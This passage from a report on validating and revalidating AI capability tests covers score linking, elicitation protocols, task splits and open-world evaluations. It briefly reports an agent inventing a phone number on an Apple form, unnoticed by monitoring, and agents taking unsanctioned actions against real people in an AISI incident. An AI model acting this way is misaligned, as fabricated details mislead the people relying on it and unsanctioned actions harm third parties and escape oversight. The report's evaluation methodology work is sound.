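where S is the score, θ is the ability and g is the group, such as models from one developer. A tight token budget can break this rule. If two models are equally good at hacking but one uses ten times as many tokens, it will score lower, and the gap will look like a difference in skill.

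*Linking* puts scores from two versions of a test on the same scale. Evaluators can run the same models on both versions, as METR did in its bridging study, or they can include some of the same tasks in both. A simple model of the second method is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where p is the chance of success and b is the difficulty of the task. Suppose an old model took the old version and a new model took the new one. On the shared tasks, the old model solves 50% and the new model 73%, which puts the new model one unit higher in ability. If the new model solves 50% of the added tasks, those are one unit harder than the shared ones, and the old model would be expected to solve about 27% of them. An evaluator can make this estimate even if the developer has withdrawn the old model.

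The method assumes that the shared tasks are equally hard in both versions. This is a safer assumption in psychology, where researchers can be fairly sure that a reprinted question is the same question, than in agent tests, where the setup can change even if the task files don't. For example, if the new version also allowed a larger token budget, some of the new model's lead on the shared tasks would be due to the budget, but the calculation would count all of it as ability.

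Cronbach and Meehl warned that a new test can stand in for an old one only if the two correlate almost perfectly. Even then, the old threshold may not suit the new test. METR's old and new suites rank the seven models with published horizons on both in the same order, and the logarithms of the horizons correlate at about 0.99, yet GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite. Shifting or stretching every score by the same amount can move a model across a threshold without changing the correlation. The main professional guidelines for testing in the United States, AERA, APA and NCME's *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (2014), cover score linking in the same chapter as cut scores, the psychologists' term for thresholds.

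### From a measurement to a claim about AI

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They start from the claim someone wants to make and ask how far it goes beyond what the test measured. A claim can be about a *criterion*, something directly measurable such as accuracy on a set of questions, or about a *construct*, an abstract ability such as reasoning. They consider five forms of validity, and the table applies each to a hacking test.

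| Form of validity | Question about a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover the kinds of hacking that matter? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict success at something observable, such as breaking into a realistic network? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect hacking skill, or something else, such as economical use of tokens? |
| External | Would the result hold with other tools, budgets and targets? |
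| Consequential | Do decisions based on the score have the effects people intended? |

Their main example, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, shows how a flawed test can still support a narrow claim. To claim only that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these, evaluators mostly need to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that it can answer scientific questions in general, they also need evidence that GPQA scores predict that ability. Comparisons with human experts provide some support, but Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that the scores predict later performance. A claim about general reasoning needs all five forms, and above all evidence that the test measures reasoning rather than memorised facts.

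Salaudeen and colleagues also note that a valid claim can become invalid "as the world changes or as new use cases emerge". They want decision-makers to set their tolerance for risk in advance, demand stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater, and publish their reasoning. If the evidence has gaps, decision-makers may still go ahead if they have a plan to limit the risk and a schedule for re-evaluation. The framework doesn't specify how soon to re-evaluate. It also depends on a theory that AI research mostly lacks. There is no agreed nomological network for hacking skill in AI models, so people can disagree about what a valid test would have to predict.

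### Six steps for revalidation

*Revalidation* means getting fresh evidence that a test still measures what people use it to measure. The theory, together with recent guidance for AI evaluators, suggests a procedure with six steps:

1. Restate the claim that the score supports, including who the attacker is, what they can spend and how long the claim has to hold.
2. Rerun anchor models in the old setup and in an up-to-date one.
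3. Change one part of the setup at a time to find out which parts matter.
4. Look for better elicitation, using different tasks from those that will produce the final score.
5. Compare the score with an outside criterion.
6. Record when the result expires and what would make it expire sooner.

Restating the claim can save a lot of work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) quotes France's national evaluation institute, which advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If a company will apply its strictest safeguards against hacking regardless of the score, it can spend its testing budget elsewhere.

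Running the anchor models in the old setup is useful because an unexpected change in their scores is a warning that something has gone wrong, although a repeated score proves little. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, warns that a provider may also degrade a model by compressing it, and suggests a quick comparison with published scores before the main run.

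### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator runs an old model and a new model in both an old setup and a new one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Old setup | New setup | Effect of the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| New model | 18% | 41% | 23 points |
| Gap between the models | 6 points | 27 points | |

The old test is still reproducible. If the evaluator runs it again next month, the models will score about 12% and 18% again. But that gap is only 6 points, compared with 27 in the new setup, so the old test misses more than three quarters of the difference. If a policy set its threshold at 20%, the new model would be below it in the old setup and far above it in the new one.

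The effect of the setup depends on the model. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and here its size is

(41 − 18) − (14 − 12) = 21 points

The new setup multiplies the old model's odds of success by about 1.2 and the new model's by about 3.2, so the difference between their gains isn't an artefact of using percentages.

To save money, an evaluator might run only the old model in the new setup. They would see a gain of 2 points, conclude that the setup hardly mattered, and correct the new model's score from 18% to 20%, when the true figure is 41%. Anchor models therefore need to include a recent, strong one. Old models are good for checking continuity with past results, but they may be unable to use the tools that have made the old setup obsolete.

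Estimating the interaction also requires enough data. With 100 tasks, one attempt at each and independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 21-point estimate is about 6 to 36 points. With 25 tasks, it would include zero. Even with 100 tasks, the 6-point gap in the old setup is smaller than its margin of error, so the old test couldn't firmly establish that the new model was better.

The table doesn't show which part of the new setup made the difference. If the new setup has a new scaffold, a debugger and a larger token budget, the evaluator can add each to the old setup separately. The score may barely change, though, if the debugger only helps an agent with enough tokens to use it. The evaluator can detect this by also removing each part separately from the new setup, because removing either the debugger or the extra tokens would lower the score. With three parts, this takes eight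 setups (the old one, the new one, three additions and three removals), which covers every possible combination. With five parts, it takes 12 setups instead of 32, but it can miss effects that need exactly two or three of the parts together.

Some of this work takes less effort than it might seem. One set of long runs is enough to draw a capability curve, which shows the effect of many token budgets. Software can also help with the experiments. Thomson's *Prism* presents a system of AI agents that investigates how a single feature of a test affects a model's behaviour, and reports that the system found a flaw in the scoring programs of an existing test of AI misbehaviour.

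### AISI's protocol for elicitation

How well an up-to-date setup works depends on the effort put into it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes the two months the institute spent standardising elicitation across its teams. It reports that methods had often been inconsistent before then, and that a technique that worked for one model or task often failed on another.

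The protocol is a checklist with three aims. For scientific rigour, researchers choose a proper baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also follow standard machine learning rules against *data leakage*, in which information from the final test gets into the preparation for it. To share knowledge, they report results in a common format and include the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The third aim is what AISI calls "craftsmanship". Researchers find and fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

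Techniques range from better prompts to teams of agents that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. A gain near the upper end of that range would exceed the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy without any further training.

The protocol also links elicitation to the attacker in the claim. Attackers differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing budget. A team of agents that costs thousands of dollars to run may be a good model of a state but not of a teenager. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may also help with forecasting, because what a skilled team can get a model to do today may be an early sign of what later models will do easily.

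Elicitation can make a test worse if evaluators tune the agent on the same tasks that produce the final score. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task whichever prompt they use. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 35%. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they finish tuning.

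The split makes the final score less precise. On a test of 100 tasks, it leaves about 25 for the final score, which doubles the standard error of a 41% score from about 5 percentage points to 10. NAAIMES says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set matters more. Evaluators with few tasks may do better to write extra ones for tuning, as METR does with its development set. NAAIMES also leaves agent tests out of the guidance's scope, although it says many of the practices apply to them. It plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

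METR's guidelines (March 2024) separate "spurious" failures from real ones. If a test machine can't download a file, for example, evaluators can repair the fault and run the task again, even during the final test. They should try to fix real weaknesses on the development tasks, but must let any that remain count in the final score. Telling the two apart takes judgement, so readers need to know which failures the evaluators treated as spurious.

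### An outside criterion and an expiry date

The best outside criterion for a hacking test would be success in real attacks, which evaluators can't arrange. They can instead use cyber ranges or records of flaws that models have found in real software, and for biology tests they can use uplift trials. None of these is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that criteria can be inadequate, and pointed out that people can eventually trust a measure more than the criterion they first checked it against. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and now trust them more than their sense of touch.

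A test's correlation with an outside criterion puts rough limits on how good the test is. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.6 means 36%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum of a quarter of the variation for a substitute task, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. But saturation can make a correlation look too weak, because when all the models score between 95% and 99%, their scores vary too little to predict anything.

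The result may also be hard to interpret. Models from 2025 beat experts on written virology questions, but novices who used them did no better in Active Site's laboratory trial. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the written test might not measure useful help, the theory that novices mainly lack knowledge might be wrong, or the trial might have been too small. Later analysis of the participants' notebooks gave some support to a fourth explanation, that the models had extensive knowledge but gave wrong advice about materials. Reading a test's records, such as transcripts, is often the quickest way to choose between such explanations. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test for the same reason.

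Once evaluators have a result they trust, they should record how long it will remain valid. In October 2024, AISI listed changes that call for new tests, including new tools such as web search, longer context windows, access to fine-tuning, and new agent frameworks or ways around safeguards developed by outsiders. A useful record would turn these into checkable conditions. For example, a company might state that its result supports a claim about attackers with less than $1,000, and that it expires after six months, or as soon as a public scaffold raises a recent anchor model's score by more than 5 points. The evaluator would have to account for the test's noise when choosing the 5-point threshold, or chance alone would keep triggering new tests.

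### Repairing a test breaks the comparison

Revalidation often turns up faults. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmark developers want to compare models over time, but many flaws appear only when a more capable model finds an unexpected shortcut. Leaving the flaw in makes the new score misleading, but repairing it means rerunning the earlier models to keep scores comparable. Releasing a repaired version can also take months.

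How much a repair disrupts comparison with old scores depends on the fault. If the scoring program rejected correct answers, evaluators who kept full logs can rescore the old runs without rerunning the old models. If a task was impossible or the token limit was too low, they can't tell from the logs what the old models would have done. In that case, they can keep the old version for the historical trend, use the repaired one for safety decisions, and run anchor models on both to link the scores. Running both versions costs more, but evaluators don't have to rely on one score for both purposes.

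Kapoor and colleagues propose adding *open-world evaluations* as another kind of evidence. In these, an agent attempts one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and experts study what it did in detail. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Evaluators can also use dry runs to find and fix faults beforehand. Fixes do much less damage here because there is no long series of scores to keep comparable.

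In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a weakness in the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The logs showed that the agent had also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which the daily monitoring had not caught and a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

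The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission took $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Other open-world evaluations have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. Experts' time is often a bigger obstacle than money, because the record of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and even a careful review may miss something important.

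Small samples are a more basic weakness. An agent that succeeds only one time in twenty could succeed in the single run that the evaluators pay for. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that differences between runs of the same agent can be larger than differences between agents, so the method can't rank models reliably. The method is also hard to replicate, because another team may intervene at different moments and the internet changes. An agent that repeats the task a year later may find a description of the first attempt. Publishing the logs lets others check the analysis but not reproduce the run.

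The weaknesses of open-world evaluations matter much less for checking an old claim that a model *can't* do something, because one genuine success disproves the claim, even if the agent would rarely repeat it. These evaluations are therefore better for showing that a test is outdated than for replacing it.

How much evidence a success with human help provides also depends on the threat. A criminal can solve a website's puzzle for an agent as easily as an evaluator can, so an assisted success is fair evidence about misuse. It is weaker evidence about an AI system acting alone, which would have to get past the same obstacles without help.

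Evaluators can't test the most dangerous abilities in the open world, though. They can let an agent submit a harmless app to Apple, but not attack a hospital's network or order materials for a pathogen. In AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people, which shows the risk of giving a hacking agent even ordinary internet access. Evaluators have to use harmless proxy tasks instead, and they still need to show that those tasks are valid.
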